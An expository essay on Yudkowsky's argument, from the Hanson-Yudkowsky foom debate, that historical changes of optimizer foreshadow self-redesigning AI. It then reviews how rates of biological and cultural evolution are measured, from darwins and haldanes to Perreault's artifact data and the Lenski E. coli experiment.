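# Changes of optimizer in the history of life and culture as precedent for self-redesigning AI

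## The argument from past changes of optimizer

Almost every intricate design on Earth came from natural selection, which has shaped organisms for billions of years, or from human thought, which has shaped tools, institutions and theories for a small fraction of that time. Both processes have themselves changed on a few occasions. Sexual reproduction changed how natural selection tries out combinations of genes, and writing and science changed how people find and keep ideas. A change of optimizer is an innovation like these, which alters how a process generates, tests or keeps improvements, whereas most innovations only add one more improvement.

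In June 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a blog essay called "Optimization and the Singularity", later retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that these rare changes of optimizer began the faster epochs in the history of life and culture, and that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would be a far larger change than any of them. The essay was part of his long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom" in the slang of the debate. Their posts appear together in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

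### Optimizers and their products

An optimizing process reliably finds rare, well-fitted designs in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky's example is a car. If someone rearranged its parts at random, the result would almost certainly not carry a passenger anywhere, let alone as well as the car did. He measures a design's improbability in bits, where each bit halves the share of possibilities that would do as well. A random search would therefore find a forty-bit design about once in a trillion (2^40) tries.

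On this account, the universe had only blind search before life began. A star that burned unusually long did not pass that quality on to the next star. This changed with the first molecule that copied itself. Some of its copies contained errors, a few of those errors made better copiers, and the search continued from them. Yudkowsky concedes that neither evolution nor a human being has consistent preferences. "Optimizing" is an approximate term for a type of work, whether or not it is done perfectly.

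Yudkowsky then separates the optimizer, the procedure that generates, tests and keeps improvements, from the things it improves. He calls these the meta level and the object level. A cat is on the object level. The procedure that produced it is on the meta level and can be stated in a few words: organisms mutate, recombine and reproduce, and selection determines which lines continue. The mathematics of natural selection is not easy, but a cat's anatomy is immensely more complicated. He finds this unsurprising, since the procedure started by accident in something like a tidal pool, while the cat is the product of billions of years of selection.

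A cat's brain also learns, which might make it an optimizer too, but Yudkowsky argues that cat brains add little to the world over time because what a cat learns disappears when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither worked out its design from scratch, and neither could learn to build what the other builds. Until recently, animal brains lacked the range of natural selection and its ability to build on earlier results. Human brains acquired both, because people make a very wide range of things and pass on their skills through language and writing.

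Whether something counts as the object level or the optimizer depends on the process under discussion. The human brain is an object-level product of natural selection, and it is also the optimizer that produced the steam engine. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is a far faster optimizer than natural selection. By his rough, illustrative figures, natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

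The last term is the protected level, an optimizer that runs in the background while its products leave it unchanged. Yudkowsky borrows the idea from programming, where an interpreter runs other programs that do not normally rewrite it. Species evolve without altering the basic cycle of mutation and selection. People accumulate discoveries without altering the brain that makes them, which has the same major parts as the brains of the first farmers. Science does teach people to think better, but only to a limited extent. The first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to reason by it. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to overlook how much the brain contributes, and he suggests trying to teach a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment.

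### Steady pressure and faster epochs

Yudkowsky says that for most of the past, optimizers exerted a roughly constant pressure, but their products accumulated faster and faster because one innovation makes others reachable. In a later post he gives the example of nerve cells, which let one side of an organism communicate with the other and so may have made large, moving animals possible. He compares the process to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but "the jumper doesn't change its legs", meaning that the search method stays the same.

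Acceleration alone therefore does not show that an optimizer has changed, as Yudkowsky accepts. Growth can be exponential with no change on the meta level, because more knowledge or more genes create more openings for improvement. Crediting a particular speed-up to a change of optimizer requires further evidence about how the speed-up came about.

Occasionally an innovation does change the optimizer itself. His standard example is sex, which added the recombination of two parents' genes to the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. His other examples are cells and DNA in biology, and writing and science in human history. He says each such change begins a new epoch in which everything goes faster. The innovations are modest, and he thinks a good programmer considering the problem would come up with bundling genes, or shuffling them, within ten minutes. These innovations had large effects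 because the process they improved was so crude.

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argues that changes of optimizer have been few because natural selection cannot favour a trait for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. The trait has to benefit its carriers within a generation or two, or it dies out. Societies face a milder version of the same problem, because better methods of thinking bring benefits slowly and uncertainly, and largely to people who did not do the work of developing them.

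The division into epochs also explains why he distrusts trend lines. Within an epoch the optimizer stays the same, so it is reasonable to extend a graph of accumulated products against time a little way. Once the optimizer changes, that justification is gone. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That pace depends partly on how fast human engineers think, so he sees no reason for it to hold if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering. He would rather plot the optimization going in against the products coming out. His forecasts therefore depend heavily on how much the optimizer changes. If the next big invention were a series of drugs worth five IQ points each, he could believe that the world economy would double every seven years or so, because the underlying structure would be nearly the same. He expects something much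 faster from an AI that improves its own source code.

### Why self-redesign would be different

A self-redesigning AI improves the algorithms and structure of its own thinking as well as its tools. Some things would remain fixed even for such a system, such as the machine code at first and the laws of physics later, but Yudkowsky argues that these would do no optimizing. In humans, the part protected from redesign is the brain, which does most of the optimizing and works the same way whatever a person learns at school. In the AI, every part that searches for improvements or judges them would be open to improvement. Yudkowsky regards this as a break with everything since the first replicator.

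An example from a later post makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other engineering task. But if the AI uses such an algorithm itself, it can install the better version, and it then brings an improved memory to its next task, which may be another improvement to itself. Yudkowsky sets this against a chain of five levels in the human case:

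- natural selection, which produced the brain's wiring;
- the brain's own algorithms;
- knowledge about how to think, such as scientific method;
- ordinary knowledge, such as how much weight steel can bear;
- the particular problem at hand, such as building a bridge.

Human achievements at the bottom of the chain improve knowledge further up, but they have not reached the brain's wiring at the top. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would connect the bottom of the chain to the top.

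He uses compound interest to show why joining them matters. A bond that pays $10 a year to an owner who spends the interest returns $30 after three years, which is growth of the form y = mt, where t is time and m the yearly payment. If the owner instead buys more bonds with each payment, the rate of growth depends on what has accumulated so far:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1.

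In general, the argument replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky says that equations like this cannot really describe a self-improving AI. He offers them as the obvious reason not to expect past trends to continue, since the future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not.

The feedback can also stop producing significant gains. One of his cases is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and, generously, that the extra speed lets it find proportionately more improvements on the next pass. It then reaches 24%, then 24.8%, and never gets beyond 25%, because each gain is only a fifth of the one before. A less trivial case is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Eurisko used rules of thumb that it could revise, including its rules for revising rules. It became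 champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before, and then it ran out of useful changes to make to itself, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules.

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear pile to illustrate the difference between an AI that fizzles and one that takes off. The reaction dies away if each fission sets off slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows if it sets off slightly more. The first pile to go critical, in Chicago in 1942, had a ratio of just 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. He therefore expects a self-redesigning AI either to stall almost at once or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range of cases in between. This part of the argument seems to me to rely least on history.

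The history of cells, sex and science does not show where the threshold lies. Eurisko had access to its own rules and did not cross it, so such access is not enough.

One objection is that each step of self-improvement might be much harder than the last, so that exponentially more rewriting produces only steady gains. Yudkowsky answers with evidence from human evolution. Selection pressure on the hominid line was roughly constant, yet the move from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the move from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about three times the size expected in a primate of human build. So blind search did not visibly run into steeply rising difficulty on the way to human intelligence. The reply is reasonable, but it covers only selection acting on brains up to the human level, and an AI would be searching beyond that level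 by other means. Yudkowsky acknowledges that deliberate redesign might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not. His 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes up the question again in a section on the returns to cumulative selection pressure.

### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky did not lay out his case as a list of premises. As an argument from history to AI, it appears to need these six:

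1. **The optimizer can be told apart from its products.** Without this, "change of optimizer" has no clear meaning. Yudkowsky admits that the line blurs. Whether cells count as a change to the optimizer is, he says, a matter of taste, since they leave the basic cycle of mutation and selection almost as it was.
2. **Speed can be compared across eras.** A claim that sex or science began a faster epoch requires some measure that applies on both sides of the change.
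3. **Each change of optimizer brought a faster pace.** This is a claim about cause and effect in each separate case.
4. **These changes explain the largest accelerations.** Sex could have sped up adaptation while the biggest jumps in the record came from something else, so this premise could fail even if every change of optimizer did bring a faster pace.
5. **The cases are alike and numerous enough to expect another.** Cells, sex, language and science differ greatly, and there are not many more to add.
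6. **Self-redesigning AI is such a change.** It has to resemble the earlier cases in whatever made them matter.

Hanson disputes premises 4 to 6. He argues that the largest accelerations do not correspond well to changes of optimizer, that whether an innovation reaches the meta level is a weak guide to how much it matters, and that an AI able to rewrite itself may lack the wisdom to do so usefully.

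The last two premises are in tension in Yudkowsky's own account. The earlier cases all kept a protected level, so the more completely an AI would break with such levels, the less evidence those cases provide about what would follow. He recognizes this. He calls the whole comparison "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions, and says he relies on other beliefs to choose his analogies. In Hanson and Yudkowsky he gives an example of a qualitative prediction: he might say that things should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should fall by half. The only past event he would compare with the arrival of self-redesigning AI is the beginning of life, and he makes that comparison to convey the scale of the event, not to extrapolate from it.

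## How to measure the speed of an optimizing process

Testing whether the evolution of sex or the rise of science began a faster epoch requires a measure of speed that applies before and after the change. Biologists, archaeologists and economists have several such measures, which sometimes give different results. For example, the pop charts turn over faster than they did in the 1960s, but the music itself has changed at about the same rate as finches' beaks evolve.

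### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky's own measure is the improbability of a design in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from 2008, gives it an exact form, which requires a ranking of all possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. The process scores two bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. Reaching the best outcome would score three bits.

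In principle, this measure puts a wing and a steam engine on the same scale, but someone has to rank the outcomes and decide which ones count as possible, and the score changes with that decision. A bird's genome is astronomically improbable if every DNA sequence of a given length counts as possible, but much less so if only sequences that produce a living animal count. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal that cruder methods approximate.

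Bits measure how far a search has got, not how fast it went. One commenter on the post objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials. Two searches that end at the same forty-bit design score the same, even if one needed a trillion attempts and the other a thousand. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment that effort is a separate question, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another. Speed is the number of bits divided by years, generations or trials. Theorists can calculate it for simplified genomes, where the maximum gain per generation depends on whether the organisms reproduce sexually, but no one can calculate it for the history of tools.

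### The time a better variant takes to spread

In his dispute with Hanson, Yudkowsky proposed a more practical measure of natural selection's speed, the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after selection pressures shift. In the simplest case, a short calculation gives this time.

Let p be the share of the population that carries the new variant, and let s be its advantage, so that s = 0.01 means carriers leave 1% more offspring. Each generation multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by about 1 + s, which adds about s to the logarithm of the odds. A variant that starts with one carrier in a population of N has odds of about 1/N. When all but one individual carry it, the odds are about N. The logarithm therefore has to climb from −ln N to +ln N, a distance of 2 ln N, at s per generation:

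T ≈ (2/s) ln N generations

For an advantage of 1% in a population of a million, this gives 200 × 13.8, or about 2,760 generations, which is about 55,000 years at 20 years per generation. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would take 38 days. Population size has surprisingly little effect, since reducing the population to a thousand only halves the time. A tenfold larger advantage, s, makes the replacement ten times faster.

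The result can also be expressed in bits. The variant goes from one individual in a million to practically everyone, which is about 20 bits (log₂ of a million). Over 2,760 generations, that is roughly 0.007 bits per generation from this one variant. Other variants may be spreading at the same time, so the replacement time for one variant does not show how fast the whole population is evolving.

The formula also leaves out the wait for a useful mutation. By a standard approximation, a new variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of surviving its first generations, when a few unlucky deaths can wipe it out. On average, about fifty such mutations have to appear for one to spread.

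In culture, s and N are hard to estimate. Nobody knows how many people could have copied the first bows, or how strongly they preferred them. People copy tools and habits from friends, strangers and rivals as well as from parents, so an idea can spread through a population within one generation. Yudkowsky's illustrative contrast between a programmer's afternoon and millions of years of selection is also uneven, because the afternoon covers only the invention of a design, while the figure for selection includes the time a design takes to spread.

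### Population, output and complexity

Historians have far better estimates of population and economic output than of replacement times, and Hanson bases his case on the economy's doubling times. Yudkowsky objects that such figures do not track optimization velocity, by which he means the rate at which a process finds and establishes improvements.

His example is a wolf that spends 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. If the number of rabbits is fixed, the improved wolves replace the old ones and the land then supports fewer wolves. Selection has established a better design while the population has fallen. He makes a similar point about weapons, which can improve for centuries without producing any food, and about industries where competition passes every cut in costs on to customers, so investors have to keep paying for better machinery and see little return.

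He still thinks population matters, but as an input. In his view, farming was important to optimization because it led to about a hundred times as many brains, along with surpluses that could support specialists. The number of farmers therefore gives some idea of how much thinking was going on, but a much poorer idea of what that thinking produced.

Complexity looks like a more direct measure of design, but George Williams asked in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) how anyone would measure an animal's complexity, and at what stage of its life. He was attacking the view, which biologists once took for granted, that life had progressed towards greater complexity, with humans at the top. A frog's genome has to build a tadpole as well as an adult, but this does not obviously make a frog more advanced than a mammal. The liver fluke, supposedly a simple animal, passes through a swimming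 stage, several forms inside a snail, a dormant stage on a blade of grass and an adult stage inside a sheep. Williams also noted that fishery biologists feared "archaic" fishes such as the lamprey and the garpike because they competed so well. Apparent progress towards a modern form may only be one set of adaptations replacing another as conditions change.

Yudkowsky would expect sex to raise the amount of complexity a species can maintain against mutation, and perhaps to speed up the replacement of old adaptations by new ones, but he does not think either effect would show up plainly in fossils. Even the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared in the fossil record over half a billion years ago, may look faster than it was. He recalls a controversy in which one side holds that the ancestors of those groups differed only modestly at the time, and that biologists see a burst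 of creativity because they know what the lineages later became.

Hanson replied that if abstractions have no useful connection to the historical record, nobody could have much confidence in them without other supporting data. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on how much one expects of them, and that he wanted only qualitative predictions. This is a fair defence of a loose theory, but it leaves no agreed test for the claim that each change of optimizer brought a faster pace.

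Complexity is easier to compare within one kind of system. *Is there a typical rate of cultural evolution?* (2024), by Tobias Wand and colleagues, uses the Seshat historical databank to follow nine characteristics of social complexity in 23 regions of the world. Societies typically took about 2,500 years to reach a high level of complexity. Early states can reasonably be compared this way because the same nine characteristics apply to all of them, but the characteristics have no counterpart in a bacterium or a finch.

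### Darwins and haldanes

Size and shape can be compared across both living things and artifacts. A tooth, a beak and an arrowhead all have a length, and the standard unit for its rate of change is the darwin, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane defined. If a measurement goes from x₁ to x₂ over a time Δt in millions of years, then

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) ÷ Δt

Because the darwin is based on logarithms, it measures proportional change, so a mouse and an elephant that both double in size over the same period have the same rate. A doubling over 1,000 years (0.001 million years) is ln 2 ÷ 0.001, or about 693 darwins.

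The haldane replaces years with generations, and proportions with the variation already present in the population:

rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) ÷ (SD × number of generations)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the logged measurements, pooled over the two samples. If it is 0.1, roughly 10% of the average, a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Over 1,000 years of 20-year generations, that is about 0.14 haldanes. Pooling matters because dividing each average by its own sample's standard deviation can make a population appear to evolve when only its spread has changed. In *Correction*, Geiger, Sanchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2023) revised a study of house mice in which they had made this mistake.

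Haldanes, which measure change in standard deviations per generation, suit natural selection better, since selection works on variation and acts once a generation. But *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* notes that published work often omits the standard deviation, and that generation times for fossil species are usually estimates. For a tool, the length of a generation depends on how a generation is defined.

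Both units measure the rate of change, even when the change is not an improvement. If an arrowhead shrinks by half, the rate is the same whether it flies better, it flies worse, or short points have come into fashion. Neither unit measures the introduction of a new principle, such as the step from a thrown spear to a bow.

### Why short intervals look fast

A more serious problem is that the measured rate depends on the length of time over which it is measured. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich drew attention to this in 1983. His *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022) gives an extreme example, using measurements of 233 fossil skulls covering about 3.2 million years. Over the whole period, brain size increased at about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. Extrapolating from the same fossils to a single generation gave a rate of 0.15,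 which is more than a thousand times faster and almost exactly the median rate in field studies of living populations.

If brains had grown by 0.15 standard deviations every generation, they would have gained about 19,000 standard deviations over those 127,600 generations. They actually gained about 13, so most of the short-term change must have cancelled out.

Gingerich plots the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval, and the slope indicates the kind of change. Steady change in one direction gives a slope of 0 because the rate is the same over any interval. Random wandering gives −0.5. A trait that fluctuates around a fixed value gives −1 because the total change stays the same as the interval grows. The slope for human brain size is −0.71. According to *Fluctuating selection*, a 2010 review, evolutionary rates in general fall with a slope close to −1 over as many as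 ten million generations, so the typical amount of change is nearly the same over short and very long intervals.

Measured rates of evolution tend to fall as the interval lengthens, for two reasons. The biological reason is that selection reverses direction and keeps traits near a slowly moving optimum, so changes over a few generations rarely accumulate. The statistical reason is that measurement error does not shrink with the interval. A 2% error between two samples taken a year apart produces a rate of 20,000 darwins, while the same error over a million years produces a rate of 0.02.

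O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that error accounts for nearly all of that increase. They randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in five datasets, including body sizes, DNA changes and extinctions, which should have destroyed any real relationship between change and time. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 comparisons of body size, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, and models fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

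On either explanation, raw rates measured over different intervals cannot be compared. Archaeologists often measure recent objects over decades and ancient ones over millennia, so recent culture will look faster even if people invent at a constant rate. For artifacts the slope is about −0.6, so a tradition measured over ten years would appear some sixty times faster than an identical one measured over ten thousand. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, a 2021 paper, recommends against using conventional rates to compare species and instead uses the variance of change per unit of time, which stays constant for a trait that follows a random walk.

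### Arrowheads and animals

The slope for artifacts comes from *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012), the first systematic comparison of cultural and biological rates. Perreault collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of objects from the archaeological literature, such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots, the bore of clay pipes and the depth of pit houses. Most of the objects were from North America. He compared these rates with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals, excluding animals from laboratories and from places that people had disturbed.

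The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artifacts and 3,187 for animals, but he did not rely on them because the intervals differed. He fitted a separate line for each group to the logarithms of rate and interval, with an allowance for the uneven number of rates from each study, and read off the rates at equal intervals:

| Interval | Animals | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| About one month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 76,104 darwins (1% change) |
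| One year | 14,707 darwins (1.4%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

Over short periods, artifacts and animals change by nearly the same amount. When the interval becomes a thousand times longer, the change in artifacts grows about sixteenfold and the change in animals only about fourfold. Most of culture's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from how well its changes accumulate.

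Perreault also allowed for generation time, since mice go through many generations in the time humans go through one. He recalculated the rates per generation, using 20 years for humans, and left out the fossils because their generation times are uncertain. Cultural change was then faster than biological evolution at every interval. He concluded that culture lets a long-lived species change over periods in which normally only short-lived species can.

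The 1,000-year comparison is stronger than the one-year comparison. A 2% measurement error alone would produce nearly the typical one-year artifact rate of 22,000 darwins, and O'Meara and Beaulieu distrust plots of rate against time even after statistical correction. But a 42% change over a millennium is hard to attribute to measurement error. Perreault also suspects that his sample misses the fastest cultural change, because archaeologists cannot easily tell whether a people rapidly changed their pottery or a new people moved in. He does not claim that his results extend to institutions, social norms or computers.

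### Pop songs and moths

Eight years later Ben Lambert, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists their data:

- 17,094 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100, 1960 to 2010;
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950 to 2010;
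- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840 to 1890;
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960 to 2008.

For each group they tracked trait scores through time, such as loud guitars, engine power, the medical subject of an article or the presence of the English aristocracy in a novel. They expressed the rates of change in haldanes because, as Cosmos magazine reported, that unit accounts for variation within a population. They compared these rates with those from long-running field studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches in the Galápagos, the scarlet tiger moth and a snail. Overall, the cultural products changed at about the same pace as the animals.

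Leroi attributes this to a taste for the familiar. Producers and buyers both avoid anything too strange, so styles vary a lot from year to year around an average that moves slowly. Guitar rock goes out of fashion and comes back, but musicians never forget how to make it.

Biologists had chosen several of these animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen, and the paper treats them as close to the upper limit for natural populations. So the finding is that pop music changes about as fast as some of the fastest-evolving wild animals. This is easier to reconcile with Perreault's fitted lines, which imply that over fifty years artifacts change about three times as fast as animals in general. Choosing unusually fast animals for the comparison could eliminate a difference of that size.

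In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected to Leroi's comparison of cultural products with animals whose generations last about a year. He thinks the biologically relevant question is how fast a species with generations as long as ours would evolve. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural products he studied changed faster than human biology. He defended the comparison because a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write, produce and release. He also admitted that his team had no suitable data on computers or mobile phones, and that computers would almost certainly have evolved very fast compared with animals.

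Perreault asks how well culture lets people keep up with a changing world, so human generations are the right unit of time. Leroi asks how much a cultural lineage changes each time someone copies it, so a generation of one year is defensible for songs. Leroi's study provides little evidence about the speed of invention, however, because the traits it measures describe style and subject matter. A medical journal can cover much the same diseases for fifty years while the treatments improve enormously.

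Other studies, which measure turnover, find acceleration. Lukas Schneider and Claudius Gros studied five decades of American, British, German and Dutch music charts and concluded that cultural processes are speeding up, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Music charts are increasingly short lived*. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) found in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* that public attention to cultural items rises more steeply and lasts for less time than in earlier decades. These findings don't contradict Leroi's, because songs can replace one another more quickly while drawing on the same stock of sounds. In that case, faster replacement is not evidence of faster improvement.

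### Which comparisons across eras are sound

Controlled experiments give the most reliable comparisons. A biologist can keep sexual and asexual populations of one organism in the same conditions for the same number of generations, and compare how quickly improvements spread or how much fitness rises. The interval and generation time are then the same for both groups, and "better" means fitter in those conditions.

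The rates of cultural and genetic evolution can reasonably be compared if both are measured in the same unit over the same interval, preferably centuries or longer so that real change outweighs measurement error. Perreault's result at 1,000 years meets that standard and suggests that culture changes about six times faster. The difference is much smaller than one would guess from Yudkowsky's contrast between a programmer's afternoon and millions of years of selection, partly because Perreault measured changes in the dimensions of ordinary objects, not the invention of new ones. His data also do not show whether writing or organised science made any difference.

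Population and output are the longest data series available for human history. Their growth is evidence about an optimizer only if one can show that better ways of finding ideas caused it, rather than new land, new crops or more people thinking in the old way.

Comparing raw rates for modern technology with raw rates for stone tools or fossils is unsound, because the difference in the time intervals over which they are measured can alone produce a sixtyfold gap. Measuring speed in bits would avoid the problem, but no one can count them outside games and simplified models. Speeds can therefore be compared across eras for some pairs of processes that researchers have measured in the same way, but they cannot yet be placed on a single curve from the first replicators to modern laboratories.

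## Natural selection before sex

The oldest optimizing process on Earth is natural selection among things that copy themselves without sex. Judging whether a later change of optimizer made evolution faster requires knowing how fast this version ran and how much design it could preserve. Mathematics and laboratory experiments on bacteria each give part of the answer.

### Copying, mutation and selection

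When organisms exchange no genes, variation comes only from mutation, the occasional error when an organism copies its genome and divides. A few of these errors help their carriers leave more descendants, so the next round of copying starts from a population with more of those carriers.

Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. The microbiologist Richard Lenski recounts the classic evidence in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that mutations making the gut bacterium *E. coli* resistant to a virus could arise before the bacteria were exposed to it. Selection then determined which mutants spread.

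Lenski also describes an experiment from the early 1950s in which Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard counted a harmless type of mutant in a steadily growing culture. The mutant's numbers rose, crashed, and then rose again. They crashed because a beneficial mutation had appeared in a cell without the harmless one, and that cell's descendants had replaced the rest of the population. Without sex, a beneficial mutation spreads with the whole genome it appeared in, and any good mutations in the genomes that die out are lost.

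### How long a genome can be

Copying errors supply improvements and also destroy them. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the resulting limit in 1971. Suppose the best sequence in a population is L bases long (a base is one letter of the genetic code), and each base has a chance u of miscopying. Suppose also that the best sequence makes σ copies for every copy an average competitor makes. A copy comes out perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). The best sequence therefore survives only if

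σ e^(−uL) > 1, which means uL < ln σ

Here uL is the average number of errors per copy. If the best sequence copies itself 2.7 times as fast as its competitors, the limit is one error per copy. A tenfold advantage raises the limit only to 2.3. Above this limit, called the error threshold, copying produces damaged versions faster than selection can remove them, and the population loses the best sequence.

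The maximum genome length depends only on the logarithm of the advantage, so a longer genome nearly always requires better copying. Halving the error rate doubles the length that selection can maintain. Real genomes fit this pattern. Viruses that store their genes in RNA, a less stable relative of DNA, make roughly one error per 10,000 to 1,000,000 bases, and most have genomes of around 10,000 bases. Coronaviruses reach about 30,000 and have an enzyme that corrects copying mistakes. *E. coli*, with DNA and several layers of correction, copies 4.6 million bases with about one mutation per thousand divisions. Only harmful errors count towards the limit. A human child has dozens of new mutations, but most fall in parts of the DNA where a change makes little difference.

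The error threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life. If early copying made one error per hundred bases, genomes could not have grown much beyond a hundred bases, but the RNA enzymes that laboratories have evolved to copy RNA are nearly 200 bases long. Accurate copying seems to need a genome too long to be maintained without accurate copying.

### Why large populations gain little speed

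The error threshold limits the amount of design that selection can maintain. How fast selection finds new improvements depends on the supply of beneficial mutations and on what happens to them after they arise.

Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, analyse an asexual population of N organisms. Each has a chance U per generation of a beneficial mutation, and every such mutation adds the same advantage s. The population produces NU beneficial mutations per generation. Most die out by chance while they are still rare, and in this model a fraction s of them survive. (The standard approximation in the previous section gave 2s because it assumes a different pattern of births and deaths.) Each survivor raises average fitness by s, so the speed of adaptation is

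v = N U s²

In a small population, doubling the number of organisms doubles the speed of adaptation. This works as long as each beneficial mutation spreads through the population before the next one starts to spread. That requires NU to be well below 1/ln(Ns), where N is the number of organisms, U is the rate of beneficial mutations per organism per generation, and s is the fitness advantage each mutation gives.

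In a larger population, several lineages with beneficial mutations grow at the same time. The mutations cannot combine in one organism, so the lineages compete and most of the mutations are lost. This is clonal interference in the broad sense. Desai and Fisher use the term only when a stronger mutation displaces a weaker one, and they focus on a related effect, in which one lineage gains a second beneficial mutation before the first has finished spreading.

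A new mutation now matters only if it occurs in one of the fittest organisms. Suppose these organisms have q more beneficial mutations than the average. They need about ln(s/U)/(qs) generations to produce an established group that is fitter still, so the front of the population advances at a speed of about qs²/ln(s/U). Meanwhile, selection takes about 2 ln(Ns)/(qs) generations to turn the fittest group into the majority, which raises the average by qs. The average therefore advances at about (qs)²/(2 ln(Ns)). In the long run the front and the average must move at the same speed, which gives q ≈ 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U). A more careful calculation allows for the fact that new mutants come from the group one step behind the front:

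v ≈ s² [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

For s = 0.01 and U = 0.00001, ln(s/U) is 6.9. The formula then gives these results:

| Population | Speed of adaptation per generation | Generations per completed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.000034 | about 300 |
| 1 billion | 0.000053 | about 190 |

A population a hundred times larger produces a hundred times as many mutations but adapts only about 1.6 times as fast. In the population of ten million, roughly one new beneficial mutation per generation survives the early risk of dying out, but only about one in 300 of these spreads to the whole population. A rougher formula in the same paper gives a ratio of 1.4, but by either estimate the extra organisms add little speed.

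Yudkowsky made a similar guess in his exchange with Hanson. Only eyeballing it, he expected optimization velocity to rise with the logarithm of population size until the population had thoroughly explored the nearby possibilities. He was thinking about the range of mutation sizes, whereas Desai and Fisher trace the logarithm to competition between lineages. In their model, the speed of adaptation has no such ceiling because beneficial mutations never run out. The model covers asexual populations, and recombination can reduce this competition by bringing beneficial mutations together, as *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes.

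### The Lenski experiment

The longest test of an asexual optimizer began on 24 February 1988, when Lenski set up twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single genotype (Fox and Lenski 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the food runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive. The strain cannot exchange genes, so mutation supplies all the variation.

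Each culture holds 10 ml, and *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* gives the ancestor's final density as about 50 million cells per ml. Each population therefore ranges from about 5 million to 500 million cells each day, well within the range where clonal interference matters.

To measure fitness, the researchers put an evolved population and a reference strain in the same flask and compare their growth rates. A harmless genetic marker turns one competitor's colonies red and the other's white. After 50,000 generations, a typical population had a fitness about 70% above the ancestor's. *The stagnation paradox* corrects the common misreading that the evolved bacteria therefore grow 70% faster on their own. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found the same long-term trend whether they calculated fitness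 per generation or per daily cycle, but the choice changed the ranking of the twelve populations.

The gains slowed greatly. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations, with w as fitness relative to the ancestor and t as time in generations:

- w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), which levels off at about 1.70;
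- w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095, which keeps rising but ever more slowly.

On the second curve, fitness is up 26% after 2,000 generations and 46% after 10,000, but it rises less than 2% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. The team then ran more than 1,100 new competitions on nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the levelling-off curve predicted a gain of 1.3% and the second curve predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved. These data give no sign that the bacteria are running out of improvements, although 60,000 generations cannot show that the slow rise would continue forever.

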